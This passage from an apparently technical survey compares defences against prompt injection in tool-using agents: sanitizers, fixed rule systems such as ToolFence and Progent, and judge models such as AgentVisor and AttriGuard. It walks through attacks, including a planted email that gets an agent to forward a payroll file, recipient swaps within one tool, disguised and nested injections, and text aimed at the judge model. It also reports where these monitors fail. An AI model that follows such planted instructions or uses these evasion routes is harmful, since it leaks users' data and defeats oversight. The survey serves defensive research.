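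The Minimizer made a different kind of mistake when the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels. It should have kept or removed these names, but it replaced them with four famous hotels that the agent hadn't asked about. A language model that rewrites arguments can invent new ones, so ordinary code should check that everything in the output was also in the input. The same check would work for the Sanitizer.

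The researchers also attacked their own defence on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to a harder attack whenever the previous one failed. The standard attack never got past the Sanitizer. Disguised attacks written in advance succeeded in 12.5 per cent of cases. An automated attacker that revised its text over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence, succeeded in another 17.5 per cent, for a total of 30 per cent. In the same test, attacks succeeded in 75.5 per cent of cases against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections and then deletes them. PromptArmor's developers had reported less than 1 per cent on AgentDojo.

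In one successful attack, the injected instruction was disguised. The Sanitizer recognised the disguise as dangerous but then wrote the instruction in plain English in its cleaned copy, and the agent followed it. A second check on the cleaned copy might have caught the instruction.

### Dropping, cutting or marking the text

When a detector finds a suspected injection, a hook can drop the whole result, cut out the suspect part, or pass the result on with a warning. The gate in *Beyond Pattern Matching* can block a result, flag it, or put it inside quotation marks. The paper's tests score only the detectors, so they don't show which response works best.

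Dropping the whole result is the safest response to a real injection because the hook doesn't need to find exactly where the injection begins and ends. But a false alarm makes the agent lose everything the tool returned. Even a correct alarm can remove legitimate text when one result contains text from several people. For example, a stranger who sends one obvious attack could make the hook drop every email in the same result. The hook can limit the damage by checking each email separately and dropping only those it flags.

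Cutting out only the suspect part preserves more of the data, but the agent may not notice that anything is missing. A summary that leaves out one paragraph can still look complete. Munirathinam warns that false alarms can silently break an agent's work, and that operators find these failures harder to notice than missed attacks. The hook can leave a short notice where it removed text so the agent can tell the user. If the detector finds only part of an injection, the rest still reaches the model.

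A false alarm does the least harm if the hook only adds a warning, because the data stays intact, but a real injection also stays in the data. The closest evidence on whether models follow such warnings comes from spotlighting, which puts markers around every tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo only from 57.69 to 41.65 per cent. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 26.45 to 23.29 per cent. A warning about one passage may work better, but neither study tested that.

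The right response to flagged text depends on what the agent can do next. A warning may be enough for an agent that only answers questions. If the agent can send money or email, the developer could drop the flagged text, or keep it and have a PreToolUse hook block sensitive calls for the rest of the run.

### The planted request in the mailbox

Nobody has tested these methods on the payroll request in the mailbox example, but the way they work suggests the following outcomes.

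| Method | Would it remove the request? |
|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Only if a rule covers requests to forward files to an outside address |
| Style detector | Probably not, because the request is short and may match the tone of the email |
| Trained detector with one score | Probably, if it recognises the request, but dropping the whole result also removes the other two messages |
| Token tagger | Probably, because the request addresses an AI assistant, and the rest of the mail would remain |
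| Sanitizer | Probably, because forwarding a file has nothing to do with writing a summary |
| Extraction alone | No, because a summary needs the body of each email |
| CheckTool | Yes, if the request makes the checking model try to send an email |

The Sanitizer and CheckTool could also damage the summary. Suppose another message is from a colleague who asks the user to send the quarterly figures to the auditors by Friday. Like an injected instruction, this request has nothing to do with writing a summary and could prompt a model to send an email, but the user would want the summary to mention it. The prompt for the check should therefore distinguish between reporting a request and carrying it out.

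The attacker could also not mention an AI assistant and ask the user to forward the payroll file to a new accountant. A token tagger that has learned to ignore instructions meant for people would not flag this, and a language model might reasonably classify it as ordinary mail. If the user had asked the agent to deal with the unread messages, the agent might send the file. The text alone may not show whether the accountant is real, so the developer would need a separate check on the recipient when the agent tries to send the email.

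## Can fixed rules stop a hijacked agent's tool calls?

Fixed rules stop most hijacked tool calls in their developers' own tests. They work best when they limit the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool. A rule that only lists permitted tools doesn't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from sending it to the wrong person.

### Why check the call

A check on a tool call only has to examine the tool's name and some arguments, while a check on text has to interpret wording the attacker chooses. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that tool calls are a natural place for a fixed check, both for this reason and because an agent can affect the outside world only through them.

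The planted message in the mailbox example might persuade the model that forwarding the payroll file is urgent, or that company policy requires it. Neither claim affects code that compares the recipient with a list of approved addresses, because the code never reads the message. The attacker can influence the code only through the arguments the model puts in the call.

The email still goes out if no rule covers it, or if the hook doesn't run on that tool for one of the reasons described earlier. The rule must also distinguish the attacker's arguments from the user's, which is harder because sending a file to an outside address may be theft in one task and what the user wants in another.

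### Writing a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens then). One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This rule runs whenever the agent is about to transfer money. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent has to wait for the user's approval. A rule can also stop the run, carry out an action the developer chose in advance, or have a language model reconsider the step.

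The rule is short because it relies on "is_to_family_member", a Python function that a developer has to supply (or have a model write), to identify family members. If the user has a son called Bob, a function that compares only names would also accept a payment to a new colleague called Bob. Comparing account numbers would be safer, but someone has to keep the list of accounts up to date.

AgentSpec intercepts LangChain's agent loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Wang and colleagues tested it on agents that received risky instructions directly, so their results don't measure protection against prompt injection. In the main test, they gave a coding agent 30 instructions for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79 per cent). The rules flagged 91 per cent when two kinds of risk were excluded because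 their programs didn't contain the intended flaw.

The rules did worse than their average in one category, flagging only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel weakness, which can leak secrets through clues such as timing. The team reviewed the flagged programs in the role of the user and allowed 58 as harmless, so a real user would have had to answer some unnecessary questions.

In a second test, the rules stopped a robot agent from completing any hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, covered 96 scenarios. But the team wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the language can express useful rules, not how well those rules would handle risks the team hadn't foreseen.

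### One check for many frameworks

AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues, modifies the software libraries that agents use to contact a model, so a company can apply the same rules across several agent frameworks. It supports 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the call to a separate service and waits for a decision.

The service first collects all the text in the arguments, including the nested text that the AWS hook described earlier would skip. It reads down to 32 levels of nesting and treats any call with deeper nesting as suspicious. In the team's tests, it found attacks nested 9 and 20 levels deep and flagged one at 50 levels for exceeding the limit.

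Next, the service compares the text with 22 patterns for known problems, such as database attacks, dangerous shell commands and access to password files. It then applies the developer's policies. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides. AEGIS can't check calls that don't go through the modified library.

These patterns would probably not stop the payroll email, which needs no database command or suspicious file path. AEGIS has a pattern for email addresses, but every email has a recipient, so a match doesn't show whether the user chose that recipient. A developer could add a policy that permits only company addresses, which would stop the attack but also prevent a user from sending the file to an outside accountant.

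### Rules for a single task

ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem by making new rules for each task. Before the agent uses any tool, its model writes rules based on the user's request, and the user can edit them before they take effect. The rules cover tools and commands, file locations, and network destinations. A separate set of baseline rules applies to every task and overrides the task's own rules. If the baseline forbids access to a folder of login keys, neither the model nor the user can make an exception for a particular task.

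In the team's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The task rules let the agent fetch pages from one address, read files and write in that folder, but not run shell commands. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The model follows it and requests a shell command. ClawGuard blocks the command because the task rules forbid the shell and the baseline forbids access to the key. The agent then saves the summary.

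ClawGuard requests the user's approval if a call matches neither a permitted nor a forbidden pattern, or if a command appears to be disguised, for example by an unusual encoding. If the user doesn't answer in time, ClawGuard blocks the call.

Rules like these suit files and websites, because a location identifies what the agent may use. They suit email less well, because permission to use the mail tool doesn't specify who may receive the mail. The rules would also need to limit recipients.

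### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Suppose the user asks the agent to read the unread mail and then send the payroll file to the company's accountant, whose address is in the contacts. In one unread message, an attacker falsely claims that the accountant has a new address. The agent uses the right tool and attaches the right file, but sends the email to the attacker. A list of permitted tools would allow this call, and so would a rule about which files may leave the company.

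Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking. Their system controls where each sensitive argument may come from. Before the run, a language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, then writes a permission for each action it expects. Each argument has one of three labels:

- "attested" means that the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record
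- "derived" means that the value must appear in a specified field of a particular tool's result from the current session
- "free" means that the agent can choose the value, because it doesn't affect security.

A permission also has a stage in the task and usually a limit on how often the agent can use it. When the agent requests a call, ordinary code applies this test:

allow = right stage ∧ right tool and effect ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0

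The symbol ∧ means "and", so the call can't run if any condition fails. The team models the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can occur only when the required tokens are present. The user's request can create a permission token. A tool result can supply a value for an argument, but it can't create a token.

In the accountant example, the recipient would be a value derived from the contacts. The attacker's address comes from an email instead, so the comparison fails. The call also fails if the agent hasn't looked up the contacts. With a limit of one use, the agent can't send the file to the accountant and then again to someone else.

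The result depends on how the user words the request. Nobody has tested the three requests below, but ToolFence's design suggests these outcomes:

| What the user asks | Where the recipient must come from | What happens to an address planted in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file to an address given in the request | The request | Blocked |
| Send the file to the accountant in my contacts | The contacts tool's result | Blocked, unless the attacker has changed the contacts |
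| Send the file to the accountant who asks for it in my unread mail | The mail tool's result | Could pass, because the planted message is in the same result |

In the third case, a narrower permission could require the address to come from a particular message, but the user hasn't said which message, and a fixed rule can only enforce a choice the user has made.

Li and colleagues measured how much the argument checks contribute by switching them off. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, with attacks in tool results and in the agent's stored memory. Without the checks, the attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, while utility under attack hardly changed, moving from 44.3 to 45.0 per cent.

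They also replayed 285 unauthorised calls, and the full system accepted five of them, or 1.75 per cent. That percentage may make the system look better than it is, because about 226 of the calls seem to be ones the team built to break the limits on stage and number of uses. Of the other 59, the check on the tool stopped 31 and the check on the source of the arguments stopped 23. The five that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as the account of a new landlord, so a check on where the value came from couldn't detect the problem.

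Benchmarks can easily miss within-tool hijacking. In the version of AgentDojo that Li and colleagues used, only 85 of 609 attacks kept the user's intended tool. A simple defence called Tool Filter, which removes every tool that a model classifies as unnecessary for the task, reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 21.2 to 1.5 per cent without checking arguments. It was noticeably weaker against within-tool attacks than against the others. It also reduced utility from 66.3 to 48.3 per cent, because it sometimes removed a tool that the agent needed.

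### Who writes the rules?

The main objection to fixed rules is that someone has to write them. Zhao and colleagues criticise AgentSpec for needing experts to write rules for each deployment. A bank and a hospital need different rules, and a new tool can make existing rules incomplete.

A language model can write some of the rules in advance. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 descriptions of the risks and a tenth of the cases as examples, and its rules caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow: when the examples named certain system configuration files, the rules could protect those files but miss similar ones nearby. Others were too broad, such as a guideline about pouring liquids safely that became a ban on all pouring and stopped a robot from watering a houseplant.

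ClawGuard, ToolFence and Progent instead have a model write rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, so a planted email can't influence the rules. For Progent, this first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules.

However, the request doesn't always reveal which tools the agent will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails also contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool. The legitimate tasks and the attack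 both arrive by email, so a rule telling the agent to ignore all instructions in emails would block them both.

Progent handles this by letting a model propose a new policy after a tool result. One model call first decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result. Only then does a second call read the result and write the proposal. Fixed code compares the new policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when:

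*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To compare a new policy *P*′ with the old policy *P*, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a tool call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If none exists, the change can only make the policy stricter, for example by limiting Slack messages to the user's own account. If one exists, the change needs approval.

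In the example, both the three legitimate tools and the forwarding need approval. The solver can prove that the agent would gain a permission, but not whether the user would want that. Shi and colleagues report that only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions of this kind, so a user wouldn't have to answer many approval requests.

Progent's best-known result, an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the policy. This was meant as a worst case, representing a careless user, but it also meant that the solver blocked nothing in that test. The low rate therefore shows that the model rarely wrote a policy that helped the attacker, but it doesn't show that the approval step works. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but this person also removed unsuitable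 rules, which takes more care than clicking "approve".

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that hostile tool results could loosen a policy during an update. The solver keeps this from going unnoticed only if someone pays attention to the approval requests.

If an attacker controls a tool's description, the model that writes the rules can also read hostile text. Progent gives this model the list of available tools and assumes the list is safe. ToolFence gives the model only descriptions that the agent's operator has reviewed, though the agent may see the originals. The defense can also fail because the model is weak. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on 283 suspicious skills from a public collection. With the weakest model for each type of attack, it prevented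 only about two-thirds of attempts to steal data or gain extra privileges. They attribute this to weaker models writing less precise rules, and say such models can mistake a malicious action for part of the task.

All three systems assume the user is honest, so the rules they write for a task don't help against a jailbreak. Only rules that apply to every task, such as ClawGuard's baseline, could still block a harmful action.

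### Test results

The table shows attack success rates and utility, first without the defence and then with it. All figures come from the systems' own developers. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System | Test | Models | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Risky instructions to coding and robot agents | – | No injection test; flagged 91% of risky programs | 58.62% → 54.26% (robot tasks) | 2.8 ms per check (coding) |
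| AEGIS | 48 selected attacks, 500 harmless calls | – | Blocked all 48 | Not tested; flagged 1.2% of harmless calls | 8.3 ms per call (median) |
| ClawGuard | AgentDojo | Average of five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% → 0% | Kept 87.4% of the original level, or 95.1% with up to three approvals (other benchmarks) | –; about 5% more tokens |
| ClawGuard | SkillInject (hostile skill files) | Same five | 34.3% → 8.3% | As above | – |
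| ClawGuard | MCPTox (hostile tool descriptions) | Same five | 37.9% → 10.5% | As above | – |
| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | – |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same | – |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 6.3 → 10.3 seconds per task |
| ToolFence | Agent Security Bench | Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | – |
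| ToolFence | MCPTox | Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | – |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | – |

The results don't show which system is best. Without a defence, the attack success rate on AgentDojo ranges from 1.4 to 39.9 per cent, because the teams used different models, attacks and selections of cases. On MCPTox, ClawGuard was tested on 438 cases and ToolFence on 150. AEGIS wasn't tested with an agent that had tasks to complete, so its results don't show whether a false alarm would make a task fail.

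In ClawGuard's attack tests, the system automatically refused every call that needed approval. Under that setting, the agent kept 87.4 per cent of its original utility, but only 78.5 per cent on web tasks. The higher figure of 95.1 per cent assumes a user who approves up to three calls per task. Such a user might also approve an attack, and the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

The simple checks take a few milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time. ToolFence is slower because it calls a language model to write the permissions and to review any action they don't cover. When Li and colleagues removed this review, utility under attack on Agent Security Bench fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, which was lower than with no defence.

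The same review helps explain the high attack success rate on AgentLAB. An attack in this benchmark spreads its instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. By the time the agent requests the harmful action, that action can look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may grant an overly broad permission, which the code then enforces as written.

Other attacks succeed without any forbidden call. Zhao and colleagues describe six such cases from SkillInject. In one, a skill for reviewing websites contains an instruction to give high scores to sustainable energy companies, and in another, a skill for editing documents contains one to delete paragraphs that mention the climate or diversity. The agent uses only the tools and files that the user expects, so rules about tools or files would allow the calls. A check would have to compare the finished review or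 document with what the user asked for to catch the change.

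## Can a second model judge a tool call?

In developers' own tests, systems that check tool calls with a second model, or a second run of the same model, stop nearly all standard injected calls. They are less reliable when the user relies on an outside source for an important detail, because a legitimate call and a hijacked one can then look alike.

A fixed rule can check whether a recipient is on a list, but not whether an unexpected step helps with the user's task. Li and colleagues describe a user who wants a specific file from a cloud drive attached to an email reply. Finding the file may take a search that rules written before the run don't cover. In another example, a website emails a login code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. That instruction comes from outside, but following it is part of the login the user requested. A model that judges each call can compare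 both steps with the user's request and determine that they serve it.

The judge is also a language model, so planted text may mislead it too. It may still help, because judging a call seems easier than resisting an injection in the middle of a task. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 often recognised injections when asked about them, but still acted on them while using tools.

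### What should the judge read?

If the judge reads the full transcript, it also reads the planted text, which may falsely claim that the user approved the call. Withholding tool results from the judge avoids this, but then it can't confirm that an address came from the user's contacts.

| What the judge reads | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Whether the call fits the request, and where each argument came from | Planted text can address the judge directly |
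| Request, proposed call and a history without raw tool results | Whether the call follows from earlier steps | The history may lack the detail needed to verify an argument |
| Request and proposed call only | Whether the call fits the request | It can't tell where an argument came from |

AgentVisor gives its judge the middle option. Ying and colleagues tested it with planted text that targeted the judge as well as the agent. With a simpler judge that lacked this separation, the agent completed 53.95 per cent of the users' tasks, because the judge blocked legitimate work along with the attack. With AgentVisor, it completed 86.85 per cent and no attack succeeded. The team credits both the separation and AgentVisor's structured checks, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

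*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge little more than the request and the tool call. In early tests, adding tool documentation or more of the history did not consistently help.

A judge that reads suspicious text can also become too strict. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor whose model reads the passages that most influenced a call. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 24 calls of each kind. In a separate test on 200 inputs, it reduced the attack success rate from 16 to 0 per cent, but utility fell from 60 to 28 per cent.

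Hiding tool results from the judge doesn't remove all of the attacker's text, because the call's arguments can contain some of it. The body of an email, for example, could include a sentence addressed to the judge. A developer could show the judge only the recipient and the attachment, but then the judge couldn't detect a secret in the body.

Developers of widely used agents have made different choices here. The next section covers Claude Code's transcript classifier and Codex Auto-review, and a later one covers LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's reasoning.

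### AgentVisor's loop, step by step

AgentVisor treats the agent as an untrusted program and places the judge between the agent and its tools. In the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the calls of an agent that ran on GPT-4o or GLM-4.7. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The agent reads the whole conversation, including any planted text, and proposes a tool call. AgentVisor holds the call.
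2. The judge receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a structured history. For each earlier call, the history gives the tool's name, its arguments and a short summary or status, but not the raw result.
3. The judge asks whether the system prompt permits this tool, whether the call's goal fits the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified or what earlier steps established. The call has to pass all three checks in that order.
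4. If the call passes, it runs. Otherwise, the judge returns a record that names the failed check and the broken rule, explains the conflict, lists constraints and restates what the agent may still do.
5. The agent writes one revised call, which runs immediately.

In the mailbox example, the first check would probably pass because a mail assistant may send email, but the second should fail because a summary doesn't require forwarding a payroll file. The judge could then return a message instructing the agent to continue with the summary without sharing any files.

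With the correction, the agent completed 66.67 per cent of tasks during attacks through tool results, compared with 13.33 per cent when AgentVisor only blocked calls. Removing the check on goals raised the success rate of these attacks to 13.33 per cent, and removing the check on arguments raised it to 8.89 per cent. The check on permitted tools mattered most when users typed the attack themselves, and without it 38.95 per cent of those attacks succeeded.

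The revised call runs without a second audit. In the team's formula, the agent writes this call from the structured history, so the planted text should no longer influence it. An implementation that kept the original conversation wouldn't have this protection. Ying and colleagues also tried up to three rounds of correction, which took 1.9 times as long. The attack success rate stayed at 1.73 per cent, and utility under attack rose only from 73.21 to 74.85 per cent.

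The summaries in the history could be another weak point. If a model writes them from the raw results, a planted instruction might survive in shortened form. Ying and colleagues don't explain how AgentVisor produces the summaries.

### Using the judge only for doubtful calls

AgentVisor needs a judgement for every tool call. In ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, the judge reviews only actions that the task's permissions don't cover. After the judge grants a permission, the agent can reuse it within its limits without another review.

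Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a system that also starts with rules, but it mainly looks for dangerous operations such as deleting files or exposing passwords. It returns one of four verdicts:

- "allow" lets the action run
- "warn" also lets it run, but reports a risk
- "block" stops it
- "review" sends it to a person or a second policy.

An attacker can hide what a shell command does, for example by encoding part of its text. AgentTrust therefore rewrites each command in several ways to reveal what it would do, without running it. It checks every version and applies the most severe verdict, so an additional rewrite can't conceal a risk. Rewriting can't reveal text that only appears when a command runs.

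AgentTrust also keeps a history of the session and compares it with seven sequences of steps. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, encodes the contents and sends them to an outside server. Each step could be harmless on its own. AgentTrust raises the risk level once enough of the steps have occurred in order.

AgentTrust has an optional judge, a second model that it consults when the rules return "review", or when they return "warn" and no sequence matches. The judge considers data exposure, damage to the system, passwords and keys, whether the action exceeds its proper scope, and whether it is reversible. AgentTrust then keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so the judge can't weaken the rules' verdict if it is misled, or clear a false alarm. If the judge is unavailable, the verdict is "review", so this part fails closed.

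By default, an action that matches no rule or risk pattern runs without reaching the judge. The payroll email would probably go out this way, because sending an attachment is an ordinary action. A stricter setting changes the default to "review".

AgentTrust's rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0 per cent of 300 scenarios. In a second set of 630, they did so for 96.7 per cent of all scenarios and about 93 per cent of the disguised commands. Yang labelled the first set himself and added rules after seeing failures on the second, so neither figure shows how the system would handle new attacks. Each scenario is a single action with an expected verdict, so the scores don't measure attack success rates or an agent's utility.

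### Finding out what caused the call

A defence can also run the agent a second time with different input and compare the calls. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tool results but replaces the user's task with a neutral instruction, such as to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent requests the same call without knowing the user's task, the tool results probably caused it.

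Two calls can differ in wording but have the same effect, so MELON describes each call in plain language and converts the description into a vector, φ. It raises an alarm when a call *c* from the real run is close enough to a call *h* from the second run:

sim(*c*, *h*) = φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / ( |φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)| ) > 0.8

For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so a reworded message to the same attacker still matches. It also stores the calls from earlier steps of the second run, because the real agent may finish some of the user's work before it follows the planted instruction. When MELON raises an alarm, it stops the whole run.

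AttriGuard does the opposite: it keeps the user's task and weakens the influence of the tool results. If the call disappears, the wording of those results probably caused it. He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the tool results on call *c* at step *t*:

CE*ₜ*(*c*) = log *pₜ*(*c*) − log *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*)

Here *pₜ*(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original results, and *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*) is the probability that it does so when the results still supply facts but no longer push it towards an action. The control effect is about 4.5 (using natural logarithms) if the first probability is 0.9 and the second is 0.01, and zero if both are 0.9. Providers of commercial models don't normally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard makes a single comparison instead.

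AttriGuard first uses a model to rewrite each new tool result. The model turns structured records into ordinary sentences and instructions into descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction for someone to send the report. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. AttriGuard then gives the agent the same request and earlier calls, with the rewritten results, and prompts it for the next step. Keeping the earlier calls fixed prevents small, harmless differences from building up over a long task.

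Ordinary code compares the two sets of calls. If the second run doesn't use the proposed tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool and arguments match exactly, the call runs. If only the tool matches, a judge reads the request, the proposed call and the corresponding calls from the second run, and decides whether the proposed call still fits the request. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task.

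AttriGuard uses the rewritten results only for this comparison, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. When He and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini directly on the rewritten text, utility fell from 70.59 to 61.76 per cent.

### The payroll email in AttriGuard

Nobody has run the mailbox example through AttriGuard, but its design suggests that it would hold the call when the agent proposes the email with the payroll file.

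The rewritten hostile message only reports that someone wants the payroll file forwarded and no longer addresses an AI assistant. In a second run, the agent reads this version with the same request and would probably write the summary without using another tool. No email in that run matches the proposed one, so AttriGuard blocks the call. The original agent gets a warning and can still finish the summary.

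If the user had written "deal with my unread mail", the agent might treat the reported request as part of its job and forward the file in the second run too. If both calls had the same arguments, the agent would send the email without the judge checking it.

MELON would probably detect the attack in the first case, because the agent would also forward the file in the second run, where it doesn't know the user's task. But MELON would then stop the real run, so the user wouldn't get a summary. If another message came from a colleague who wanted the quarterly figures, the agent might send those too in the second run. This wouldn't cause a false alarm unless the agent also tried to send them in the real run.

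### Test results

The table shows AgentDojo results for one type of attack, in which the planted text looks like an important message from the user. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it, as the system's own developers reported it.

| System | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Added model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor | GPT-4o | 45.14% → 0.69% | 85.00% → 85.00% | 57.74% → 63.75% | One audit per tool call, and one agent call after a failed audit |
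| AgentVisor | GLM-4.7 | 15.18% → 0.91% | 87.50% → 90.00% | 88.67% → 87.07% | As above |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51.03% → 0.95% | 80.41% → 68.04% | 54.05% → 32.91% | One agent call per step |
| MELON | o3-mini | 30.37% → 1.75% | 57.73% → 50.52% | 44.99% → 32.11% | As above |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.99% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% | 31.29% → 50.00% | One agent call per step with a tool call, rewriting of new results, and sometimes a judge |
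| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.11% → 0% | 59.78% → 54.35% | 43.08% → 47.62% | As above |

AgentVisor's utility figures without an attack are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests that the team used 40 tasks rather than the 97 in AgentDojo. With 40 tasks, a single task would change a result by 2.5 percentage points.

AgentVisor also did well when the user typed the attack. On OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of text-processing tasks, seven types of attack on GPT-4o had success rates between 83 and 97 per cent without the defence and zero with it. The defence lowered utility when there was no attack from 94.25 to 91.35 per cent.

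Two studies tested MELON with Llama 3.3 70B and got different results. Zhu et al. reported an average attack success rate of 1.27 per cent across four attacks, while He et al. measured 10.46 per cent with a different selection of attacks. MELON checks only tool calls, so it can miss attacks that do harm through the agent's text. Of 66 successful attacks that Zhu et al. examined, 73 per cent worked this way, for example by having the agent recommend an expensive purchase.

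Zhu and colleagues call MELON provable, but the proof covers an extended version that repeats the second run with *n* different neutral instructions and averages the scores. If attacks have an expected score of μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of missing one is at most exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²). With 100 instructions, an expected score of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is about 0.0003. It assumes errors are independent, but 100 runs of the same model on the same text could easily share a mistake. The 100 extra runs at every step would also take a lot of compute.

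All three systems noticeably slow the agent or increase its computation. On tasks without an attack, AgentVisor increased the average time from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the second run can happen in parallel. In a test with attacks, AttriGuard increased the time from 11.48 to 32.40 seconds with Gemini and from 14.23 to 41.22 seconds with Llama. He et al. also report that the agent used about twice as many tokens with Llama, not counting those used by the rewriting model and the judge.

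### When the user relies on outside information

MELON raised a false alarm on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Removing the user's task barely changes what the agent does, because the agent still reads the instructions in the list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms identify a real risk, since anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. But the user did ask for the tasks on the list, and MELON stops the run even if nobody has tampered with the list.

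He et al. excluded such cases from AttriGuard's tests, along with attacks that only affect the agent's text. This removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. The 0 per cent attack success rate therefore doesn't apply to tasks in which the user lets an outside document decide the very action the attacker wants.

A more common problem occurs when the user chooses the action but a tool supplies a detail. Ahad and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so outside information necessarily influences the transfer. A planted instruction that changes the recipient to Mallory is also outside information influencing the transfer, but the user never authorised that change.

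The team built 24 cases to separate influence from permission. Each case had two versions with the same authorised action, but the user supplied the necessary value in one and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. The team measured how much the user's request and the outside text each supported the call, using a score modelled on CausalArmor, another defence of this kind. Moving the value to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases. This harmless move changed the score more, on average, than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. When the team set the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms, the score caught only 12 or 18 of 48 unauthorised calls, depending on which model computed it.

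AttriGuard also performed poorly on these cases. Over 240 runs of each kind, it blocked 47.1 per cent of authorised calls and 36.3 per cent of unauthorised ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer unauthorised calls blocked to 14.6 points more, so the test doesn't show which kind AttriGuard is more likely to block.

The judge did distinguish between the calls it reviewed, blocking 85 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 66 per cent of the authorised ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls went ahead without review because they exactly matched a call from the second run, compared with only 70 authorised calls. A developer could also send exact matches to the judge when the call moves money or shares data, though this would probably block more legitimate calls too.

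These were constructed cases, and AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let an agent complete 14 ordinary tasks. When the tool results contained conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The agent usually went on to do what the user wanted after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call (12 of 13 cases), but never after it blocked an authorised one (0 of 9).

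The team also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard it tested. If the intervention left a whole group of tool results empty, the next group of calls could run without the normal check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. A developer who tests a judge should therefore also test the call that follows a block.

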